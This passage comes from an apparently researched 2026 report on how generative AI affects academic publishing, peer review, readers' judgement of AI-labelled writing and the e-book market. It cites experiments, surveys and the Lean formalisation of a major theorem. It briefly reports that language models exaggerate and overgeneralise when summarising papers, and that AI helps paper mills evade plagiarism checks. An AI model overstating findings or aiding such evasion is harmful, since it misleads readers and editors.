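The clearest causal evidence that models save time comes from a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, which Achim also cites. They gave ChatGPT to a random half of about 450 professionals doing short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be due to faster writers choosing AI. But the tasks took less than an hour, and nobody had to rely on the results afterwards.

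The largest study of research output, by Kusumegi and colleagues, is observational and covers 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. The researchers counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that showed signs of AI, then compared the change in that author's output with the change for similar authors whose abstracts showed none. AI use was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The researchers excluded the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the result.

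Kusumegi and colleagues state that this does not establish cause and effect. Someone may turn to a model because they already have three papers to finish. The study can detect AI use only when an author posts a paper, so every author's first month as an "AI user" necessarily includes a paper. The increase is probably real, given the experiment, but its size is uncertain. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later effects to be much larger than the ones they measured.

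### Are the extra papers any good?

Readers used to treat good prose as a sign of careful research, because both took effort. Kostakos (2026) writes in *Ignore the Writing* that academic papers also served as "proof of work" until competent prose took no effort to produce.

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether complex writing is still a sign of quality. They measured the complexity of each preprint's writing using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the AI conference ICLR. These scores make the finding considerably more convincing, because publication within at most 18 months is a crude measure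 of quality.

The best evidence on what editors receive comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on the abstracts of every first submission since 2021. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the same months of 2022–23. ChatGPT was already available for half of the earlier period, so the comparison may understate the change. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

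| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did no visible harm, but heavy use was associated with much worse results. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Much of the gap may therefore reflect who relies heavily on AI, rather than AI making the papers worse. The researchers suggest that authors with weak manuscripts may use it as a last resort. Editors receive more weak papers whichever explanation is correct.

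Gartenberg and colleagues also asked why the volume rose, using a stronger design. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in 24 journals, and some schools then published much more in those journals. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar records before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT appeared, the responsive schools submitted more AI-assisted papers than their matches did, but not more papers with little or no AI. All the schools had access to the same tools at the same time, and the researchers classified them using data from before ChatGPT. The results support the idea that pressure to publish leads academics to use the time they save to produce extra papers. However, the measure of pressure is indirect, and the effect is weaker when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded.

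### More papers than reviewers can read

Submissions have grown quickly across scholarly publishing. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. According to Achim, submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) notes that submissions to CHI, a conference on how people use computers, rose from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026.

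The shortage of reviewers began before ChatGPT. At six ecology and evolution journals that Achim mentions, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. In a large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so reviewers agreed to at least as many reviews in 2024 as in 2018.

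In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an editor named Albert described seeing more incoherent or unsuitable papers and rejecting them faster, but could not tell whether AI was responsible for the increase. Albert also acknowledged that faster rejection might turn away strong work before a specialist had read it.

At *Organization Science*, volunteers took on the extra work. The journal went from 6 deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Any measure of the time AI drafting saves authors should also count the hours these editors spend.

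Achim's mathematical model shows how the problem could get worse even with ideal editors. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but an editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of work to produce, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. As producing them gets easier, the editor has to demand ever more ambitious papers to tell the two groups apart, and those take longer to review. Past a certain point, reviewers confirm less knowledge in the same number of hours. Because they volunteer partly to contribute to science, some of them then stop reviewing. But if the editor can observe quality directly, easier production never reduces the amount of confirmed knowledge. The model explains why easy checking matters so much, but it is not evidence that this decline has begun.

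### Limits on submissions

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two papers a month. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, argues that such a quota does more than reduce volume, because it makes authors choose their best work. Suppose an author has M drafts with quality spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and may submit only the best K. The expected average quality of the submitted papers is

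1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

With a quota of two, an author with four drafts submits papers averaging 0.70. With nine drafts the average is 0.85, and the reviewers' load is the same. Weak extra drafts make the gain smaller, but they can't lower the average if the author ranks the drafts correctly. That assumption is reasonable. Lawford cites a study of the machine learning conference ICML in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

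A submission fee also discourages weak papers. *California Management Review* introduced one in September 2026 after finding its submission caps insufficient. A fee lets an author with five excellent papers submit all five, which a cap may not, but it can shut out authors with little money.

Even rejected papers count towards arXiv's cap of two. The cell biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' spare time. This is a fair criticism of a permanent cap, but arXiv describes its own as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

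### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI might speed up peer review as well as drafting. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than each paper's top-rated human reviewer on a composite of three quality criteria. A single AI reviewer made 27.1% of the points a human reviewer had made, close to the 25.8% made by a second human reviewer.

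But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second person would. One AI report alongside two human ones therefore looks more useful than a panel of AIs.

Reviewers' own use of AI is less encouraging. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI use. After allowing for differences between reviewers and between manuscripts, Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews focused more on theory and less on data. Reviewers may use AI when they are short of time, so haste could explain part of the difference. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), another theoretical model, describes how a journal can end up with more reports but less information. In the model, AI makes it easy to produce a plausible review without much thought, which attracts reviewers who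 would otherwise have declined.

Faster checks may also attract more submissions. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) shows that AI screening shortens the wait for a review only if it frees more reviewer time than the extra submissions take up. Checking for errors does not help with papers that are correct but barely worth publishing.

### The case for speed

For many researchers, AI drafting removes a burden unrelated to the quality of their science. An oncologist in Seoul may need weeks to write up results in English, while a colleague in Boston needs days. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred language background roughly, from authors' names and institutions. Among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, AI use was associated with 43.0% more papers on arXiv and about 89% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. Among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase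 ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%.

Evidence from *Organization Science* is less encouraging about whether AI helps these authors get accepted. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were about 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review, and AI use did not narrow the gap. Both findings can be true, because researchers can write more papers without getting a larger share of them into a selective journal. Topic, theory or methods may keep these teams out more than their English does. They still benefit from the hours they save, which they can spend on the science.

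Speed also benefits readers when the result is useful. If a trial shows that a common treatment does harm, every week of delay exposes more patients to it. Avasthi argues in a post that researchers who use AI tools and automated laboratories can now go from question to result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi used a similar method for the post, which began as a list of grievances that Claude organised and Avasthi then revised.

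But writing is only part of the delay. Cutting it from four weeks to one makes little difference to a biomedical paper that then spends months at a journal. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison to adding lanes to a highway when the hold-up is a tollbooth. Faster writing helps most when papers face little or no wait after submission, as with preprints.

The strongest argument for AI drafting is that the same technology can also check the draft. If authors have a model look for unsupported claims, arithmetic mistakes and missing references before they submit, they can spend less time checking and leave fewer errors for other people. In the first example, two fewer surviving errors were enough to turn the loss into a gain. This works only if the model finds real errors without raising too many false alarms, which reference checkers still struggle to do.

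### The enormous theorem

AI checking has gone furthest in mathematics. Over several decades, about 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles, so hardly anyone could hope to check it all.

The company Axiom Math did so with AI in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as about 43.1 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Reading those lines at one per second without a break would take 16 months.

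Nobody has to, because of how Lean works. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. A person or a model defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k.
2. The proof starts with two such numbers, r + r and s + s.
3. It rearranges their sum into (r + s) + (r + s), which fits the definition.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, checks that each step follows from the ones before.

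If a model skips a step or relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, the kernel rejects the proof. A hallucination in the argument therefore forces the agents to try again but doesn't affect readers. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues confirm in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step.

The project also exposed human errors. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton and colleagues found a different way to prove it.

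In this case AI was both faster and more accurate than people. But the case is a poor guide to AI-drafted prose, because the agents wrote code that a machine could test. People still had to check that the definitions and the final statement meant what mathematicians intend, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also can't check whether a result is interesting or an explanation is clear.

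### Why history and medicine are different

Suppose a model drafts a book on medieval England and writes that a village's harvest failed in 1316 because of rain. To check this, a historian has to find the estate's accounts, which may exist only on parchment, and read them. The accounts may record a poor harvest without giving a reason, and then the historian has to judge whether "because of rain" is a fair inference. Software can confirm that the archive's catalogue lists the document, but that is little evidence that the claim is true.

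Software can recalculate the percentages in a clinical trial report and detect when the patients in two groups don't add up to the total, but the text alone can't establish whether the patients existed or took their tablets. Someone has to inspect the original records or repeat the trial to find out, and either may cost far more than writing the paper.

In Achim's terms, a proof checker lets an editor observe one important kind of quality, and few fields outside mathematics have anything like it. But what can be checked also varies within a paper. A computer may be able to verify a table of grain prices in a history paper, for example, but not the introduction to a mathematics paper. Authors in any field can therefore use AI most safely for the parts of a text that somebody can check quickly.

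### Sameness

If thousands of authors use a few models, their texts may start to sound alike and cover the same subjects. Signs of this include the AI reviewers that made the same points and the marker words described in the first section. Requarth also cites a 2026 *Nature* study in which Hao and colleagues concluded that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow science's focus. That study concerns AI in research generally, so it provides little evidence about drafting.

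The best counterevidence comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that AI users drew on a wider range of sources. After authors began using AI, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books than comparable authors, and the works they cited were slightly newer and less famous. The study also found that after Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023, readers who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there at a 26.3% higher rate, relative to readers who came from Google. This is better evidence of causation because Microsoft, not the readers, chose the launch date, although the launch may also have attracted a different kind of reader to Bing.

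Both sides could be right, because each author may find more unusual sources while authors as a group drift towards the same topics and phrasing. An author who cites a book at a model's suggestion may not have read it.

### Lost practice

Writing is also a way of thinking. A researcher who struggles to explain a result may discover that the explanation doesn't work, and someone who reads 50 papers for a review learns which ones to distrust. Gartenberg and colleagues worry that researchers who delegate this work will lose the ability to recognise a good question. That loss would also make later drafts harder to check, because a person needs expertise to notice that a fluent paragraph is wrong.

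Defenders of AI drafting can answer that writers can delegate drafting and still do the thinking. Gartenberg and colleagues themselves used AI to outline sections and find phrasing, then revised the text extensively, and Pangram classified the result as human-written. An experienced scientist who delegates the first draft of a methods section probably loses little. For someone writing in a second language, much of the lost practice is in writing English, which is not the purpose of the research.

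This reply is weaker for students, who do not yet have the judgment to supervise a model. Neither side has much evidence, and none of the studies above followed trainees long enough to compare those who drafted with AI with those who did not.

### Paper mills

Paper mills also benefit from text that is quick to produce. A mill that reuses wording risks exposure because journals use software to compare each submission with published work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a demonstration that produced three differently worded manuscripts in roughly two hours each, all below the software's warning thresholds. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reports that AI is helping mills grow, and that AI-generated articles have appeared under the names of real researchers who did not write them.

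Submission quotas do little to stop paper mills, because a mill has many customers and each may need only one paper. Journals would do better to verify authors' identities and ask for the underlying data. A determined mill can fake data too, but investigators can test more in a fake dataset than in a fluent paragraph.

The best defence of AI drafting is that it did not create the demand for paper mills. Mills were selling papers before ChatGPT because some employers and universities reward people for the number they publish. A ban on AI drafting would leave that reward in place and take a useful tool from honest authors, while mills would have every reason to ignore it. But AI drafting can still increase mills' sales by making papers cheaper, even if buyers' motives stay the same.

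## How do readers judge AI writing, with and without a label?

Most readers can't reliably tell AI text from human text. In blind tests, general readers often like a short AI passage slightly better than a human one. They usually rate the same text a little lower when they learn that AI wrote it. But in one experiment that asked people to give up real money to keep reading, the label didn't change how much they offered.

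Readers who prefer the AI passage in a blind test may have recognised it as AI writing and liked it anyway. Readers may also mind being deceived about AI text even if they can't recognise it.

### Can readers recognise AI text?

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people could recognise AI text, images or voices. Text was the hardest to recognise. People did clearly better than a coin toss in only 2 of the 24 results for text. Readers of Hungarian stories got 66% right. In a chat experiment, people got 85% right if they knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot, but only 52% if they didn't. Twenty surgeons who read full research manuscripts of about 2,500 words got 54% right.

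The count of 2 in 24 somewhat understates how well readers did. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers instead of the number of judgements, so very small groups of readers could not count as better than chance, including two raters who recognised 97% and 99% of AI-written personal statements.

People who often write with AI seem to be much better at recognizing its text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested five people who often wrote with language models and four who did not. The frequent users caught 92.7% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. The others caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 52.5%, which is close to guessing. When the five frequent users voted on 300 nonfiction articles, the majority was wrong about only one, according to *Beyond Detection* (2026). These results show that some people have this skill, but a sample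 of nine is too small to show how common it is.

Readers apparently struggle to recognise AI writing even in a subject they know. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts from that field. The abstracts were either originals from before ChatGPT, versions edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, or ones the model had written from the full paper. About half the participants had to guess which of the three kinds they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, about what random guessing would give, and took 20 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts for human work. One participant thought that "a well educated researcher" had written an abstract that came from the model.

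Wrong guesses can also hurt human authors. In May 2026, critics accused the author of a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, which published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The misconduct allegation failed, and the story won the overall prize.

Readers also use "AI-generated" as an insult. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others apparently meant only that the writing was shallow or formulaic, so such reviews are a poor measure of how many books AI wrote.

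### Which text do readers prefer when they don't know its origin?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most detailed blind comparison of literary prose. In the study, 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of what should happen in the new excerpt.

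The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They kept the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training data and checked that the generated excerpts did not copy the books.

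The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between two unlabeled excerpts, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| Readers | AI text | Better written | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted models | 27% | 29% |
| | Model trained on the author | 58% | 74% |
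| General readers | Prompted models | 57% | 51% |
| | Model trained on the author | 70% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, the odds of choosing AI are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds of choosing the human are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, about 5.4, even though readers chose AI only 2.33 times as often. Likewise, the paper describes a six- to eightfold preference for human work among the trained writers when the models were only prompted, but these writers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

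*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports higher figures for what appears to be the same contest. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and AI writing in 62% after the models received the extra training. Majority votes would explain the difference. Three experts judged each pair, and if each independently chooses the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, at least two of the three will choose it about 83% of the time. Some of the experts later said in interviews that learning they had preferred AI writing shook their confidence in their own taste.

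Clichés help explain why the writers disliked the prompted text. The more confidently the detector Pangram identified an excerpt as AI, the less likely the writers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that link. General readers minded these traits much less. After the AI models' extra training, Pangram flagged only 3% of their excerpts, down from 97%, and the writers' dislike largely disappeared.

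The experiment doesn't show that readers prefer AI to Han Kang. The human excerpts were imitations that talented early-career writers produced for $75 each, and a novelist may write better in their own voice than in someone else's. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so their average combines very different tastes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with prompting alone.

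A much larger but looser test points the same way. In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson with five pairs of passages. According to Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the AI had picked an existing piece of strong writing and written its own version. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. With so many readers, the figure is precise for those five pairs, but a different five might have reversed the result. FlowingData (2026) objected that the passages were too short to need sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers.

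Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on whole books. Chakrabarty and colleagues used excerpts partly because the models of the time could not sustain a plot, a theme and good prose for thousands of words. Models have improved since, but readers judge a novel on things a 450-word excerpt can't show, such as whether the ending follows from the beginning. A phrase that is pleasant once may become tiresome when repeated throughout a book. Excerpts are also a limited test of nonfiction, where a reader has to follow an argument through several chapters.

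### What a label changes

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers show everyone the same text and tell a random half that AI wrote it. Any difference in ratings between the two groups must then come from the label or from chance.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments of this kind, mostly with poems and stories by ChatGPT. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and led half the participants to believe that Brown wrote it. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, used two stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For news, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, made an article about universal basic income look like a BBC web page. Half of their participants saw a note at the end saying that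 ChatGPT had generated the article.

| Experiment | People | Text | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 | Poems and short stories | Ratings 6.2% lower on average |
| Abel and Johnson | 654 | One short story | Ratings 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Todasco and Cesare | 254 | Two 200-word stories | 4.52 instead of 4.72 out of 7; could be chance |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | News article | Perceived accuracy 0.16 points lower on a 5-point scale |

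All four differences are fairly small and in the same direction. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations would move a story from the middle of the ratings to about the 39th percentile. The drop that Todasco and Cesare found was not statistically significant, but at 0.20 points from 4.72 it is about 4%, close to the average that Raj and colleagues found. With 254 people, the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size. It did find that people with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend a story if it had an AI label. This penalty disappeared among people who liked AI.

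Raj and colleagues tried to remove the penalty for an AI label by changing the genre and the narrator, having people read about AI's abilities first, and giving the model a name and a gender. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that none of this reliably worked. Readers judged a story just as harshly when they believed that a person had written it with AI's help, even when it was an award-winning story by a human. However, the data come from March 2023 to June 2024, and Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* notes that attitudes may change as AI writing becomes more common.

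False labels can show how far a label moves a choice between two texts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. For 30 of these styles, they paired an English translation of Queneau's version with one by GPT-4 and asked 556 people which fitted the style better:

- without labels, people chose the AI version 55.3% of the time;
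- with correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time;
- with the labels swapped, they chose it 61.5% of the time.

The texts were identical, so the gap of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels is the effect of attribution. Some of it may come from Queneau's fame, because the human label named him. The researchers also tested neutral labels, but only on AI models judging the same pairs. Those models showed a much larger gap than people did, at 34.3 points. An author who asks a chatbot to choose between a human draft and an AI draft can avoid this effect by leaving off the labels.

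The news experiment is especially useful because it used a random sample of British adults, not people who had signed up for online studies. The label made them less interested in the policy but did not change how much they supported it. People who had first read a short explanation of generative AI reacted less strongly to the label, which suggests some of the effect came from unfamiliarity. Only about half the sample had heard much about generative AI in mid-2024, so the effect may be smaller today.

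*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research on headlines suggesting that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody supervised the work. A longer notice explaining the human checks may reduce trust instead of restoring it. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, summarises an experiment with 34 news readers in which detailed disclosures reduced trust. One-line labels did not, but they left readers searching the article for signs of AI. The participants suggested showing the details only to readers who ask for them. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and in another study, listing an article's sources did reduce the loss of trust.

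Labels did not reduce trust in the research abstracts. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in AI-edited abstracts was 0.28 when readers had to guess the origin and 0.83 when they knew it. For human abstracts it was 0.38 and 0.78, and for fully AI-written ones 0.51 and 0.54. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that readers rate AI-edited abstracts most favourably, but readers trusted them most only when they were labelled. Different small groups saw the labelled and unlabelled versions, so these differences are uncertain. Still, readers who know a field and use AI themselves may react to a label differently from the general public.

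### What people say they would buy

Most of these experiments asked for opinions. Abel and Johnson also stopped the story halfway and asked each participant how much of a 50-cent bonus they would pay to read the end. A price would then be drawn at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much would pay the drawn price and read on. Participants did best to answer honestly, because offering too little risked missing the ending and offering too much risked overpaying.

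People offered about 18 cents on average, and the label changed that by only 0.2 cents. It also made almost no difference to how long they read or how many minutes they would type to see the end. Yet 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Even they offered about the same amount whichever label they saw, although they rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower.

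This is good evidence that a low rating doesn't always mean a lost sale. But the participants had already read half the story and may have wanted to know how it ended. A reader who dislikes AI might never open such a book, and spending 18 cents is a much smaller decision than buying a hardback.

Survey answers have the same weakness as the opinions in this experiment, since nobody has to act on them. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises* describes a poll carried out with Black Château, a book marketing firm. In it, 56% of Americans wanted to know about AI use before starting a book, and many said they would feel less fulfilled if they found out afterwards. In a survey from the storytelling platform Wattpad, 92% of readers said it is important that humans are involved in writing and producing books, according to Jane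 Friedman's *New Wattpad survey shows young people skeptical of AI-generated work*. But a book that a model drafted and a person edited also involves a human, so that answer doesn't show which books these readers would refuse to buy.

In a 2025 survey of 3,000 US adults, which the company Raptive presents in *The “AI stink” is real, and it’s costing brands*, trust in content was nearly 50% lower when people suspected that AI had made it. That is many times the effect in the labelling experiments, probably because the two measure different things. Researchers assign labels at random in the experiments, but the survey respondents formed their own suspicions. A dull article can make a reader both suspect AI and distrust the content, so trust could be lower among suspicious readers even if the suspicion itself had no effect.

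The survey's other well-known figure is a 14% fall in purchase consideration and in willingness to pay a premium. PPC Land explains that this refers to products advertised beside the content, such as a saucepan next to a recipe, so it is not evidence about whether people would buy an AI-written book. ContentGrip's *AI suspicion is costing brands real money* describes Raptive as an advertising network for online publishers, so the company stands to gain if advertisers value human-made content more.

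### Is the label penalty unfair?

The Queneau experiment offers the strongest case for calling the label's effect prejudice. Whether a passage sounds like Cockney depends on its words, all of which the reader can see, and not on who wrote it. Yet the label changed people's answers. Haverals and Martin also found that people praised a feature under one label and criticised the same feature under the other.

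Other judgements depend on things readers can't see, such as the author's effort, and a label gives readers useful information about these. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes with a human label and 6 minutes with an AI label, and people who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more. Caring about effort makes sense when choosing a 400-page history of Rome, because a buyer can't check the research in the shop, but it makes less sense after reading a whole 200-word story.

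Personal testimony is a better reason. Someone who reads a memoir about losing a child wants to hear from a person who went through it. If a model made up the experience, the book doesn't offer that, however moving the prose. Raj and colleagues found that perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings better than anything else they measured, including effort and emotional depth. This fits the argument about testimony, but readers applied the same penalty to stories about aliens and robots, which don't report anyone's real experience.

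For news and other factual writing, the main concern is accountability. A reader who learns only that ChatGPT generated an article doesn't know whether anyone checked it or would correct it. Unchecked AI drafts often contain errors, so it is reasonable to trust such an article slightly less. The drop Wang and colleagues measured was only 4% of the scale. But if a named editor checked the article against its sources, the same drop would be unfair to the editor.

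Some readers object to AI writing for reasons unrelated to the text. Among the participants who told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing, 81.1% said it was more meaningful, 63.9% cared about writers' livelihoods and 32.5% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. These are legitimate reasons to choose one book over another, but poor reasons to give an AI story a low mark for characterisation, because they don't affect how well its characters are written.

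The penalty is hardest to defend when a person did most of the work. An author who spends two years on a novel and has a model check the dialogue has supplied the effort and experience, and is responsible for the result. Yet readers in these experiments marked such collaborations down as much as stories written entirely by AI. Their suspicion may have been reasonable, since "with the help of AI" can mean almost anything, but a more precise label would let them judge each case on its merits.

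### Why a pleasing passage may still be wrong

None of the blind comparisons tested whether the text was true. This hardly matters for fiction, but readers of nonfiction could prefer a model's text in every comparison even if its facts were wrong. They can judge rhythm and clarity from the page, but they usually need another source to check a fact.

The overgeneralisation described earlier can make a sentence read better. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is shorter and clearer than "The drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 who finished the trial." Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that language models tended to exaggerate and overgeneralise when summarising scientific papers. Participants in their own experiment saw only titles and abstracts, so their trust ratings could not reflect whether an abstract matched its paper.

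Perceived accuracy is also a poor measure of real accuracy. In the news experiment, readers rated the same article as less accurate when it had an AI label. Readers who rely on labels could therefore distrust accurate labeled articles and believe false unlabeled ones.

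## What have AI-written books done to the book market?

AI has greatly increased the number of new e-books on Amazon, but most AI books sell poorly. Two large studies agree on this but differ on how human authors have fared. In one, self-published novels without detected AI text earned less at launch in 2025 than in 2023. In the other, human-written books of all kinds attracted about as many readers as before. Whether AI books hurt human authors could affect lawsuits such as *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the judge was concerned about a flood of competing books.

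### A fifth of the novels, an eighth of the sales

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* covers self-published e-books in romance, thrillers, fantasy and other genre fiction, released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers excluded books that had hardly sold, drew a random sample of the rest and ran the full text of each through the AI detector Pangram. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. The table covers each book's advance orders and roughly its first three months on sale.

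| Passages flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The books in the last row, called AI novels below, made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales. All the other books made up 80% of titles and 87.9% of sales. The ratio of sales share to title share is 0.605 for AI novels and 1.099 for the others, so an AI novel sold about 55% as many copies as another novel, on average. The figure is 58% if the cut-off is 10% of passages instead of 25%, and 49% if it is 50%, so the result doesn't depend much on the cut-off.

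A few AI novels sold very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon took its share. One pen name's eight AI novels earned $1.7 million within a year. But Krass notes that some of Bill Johns's 445 books have sold no copies.

The romance writer Coral Hart used chatbots to publish 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per novel. That would be a poor return on a book that took a year to write, but it can be a good one on a book that took a few days. Hart's total had reached 370 novels by November 2026, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software.

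Most authors who tried AI did not speed up like this. The study followed 824 pen names after their first AI novel, and 311 of them published more books per month than before.

The bestselling AI novels also shared more unusual phrases with existing books. Among the 50 top earners, 45.0% of the words belonged to phrases found in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. The figure was 37.7% for the 50 top earners without AI text and 19.1% for novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from writing popular genre fiction, with or without AI, and the measure can't show that a model copied any particular book.

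### Why the growth figures differ

Krass reports that the catalogue grew 38-fold while sales grew 7-fold. The study's summary gives 19.2-fold growth in the number of books selling and 8.9-fold growth in revenue. All four numbers are correct but measure different things.

| What the study counted | Growth from early 2023 to early 2026 |
|---|---|
| All books released since January 2023 | 38.3-fold |
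| Books that sold during the quarter | 19.2-fold |
| Copies sold during the quarter | 7.3-fold |
| Revenue during the quarter | 8.9-fold |

The 38-fold figure is a running total. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold by the thirteenth quarter. The average quarter therefore had about three times as many releases as the first (38.3 ÷ 13). That is a big increase, but comparing a running total with a single quarter's sales is misleading.

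The other two figures are easier to compare because both cover one quarter. Revenue per selling book fell to about 46% of its starting level (8.9 / 19.2).

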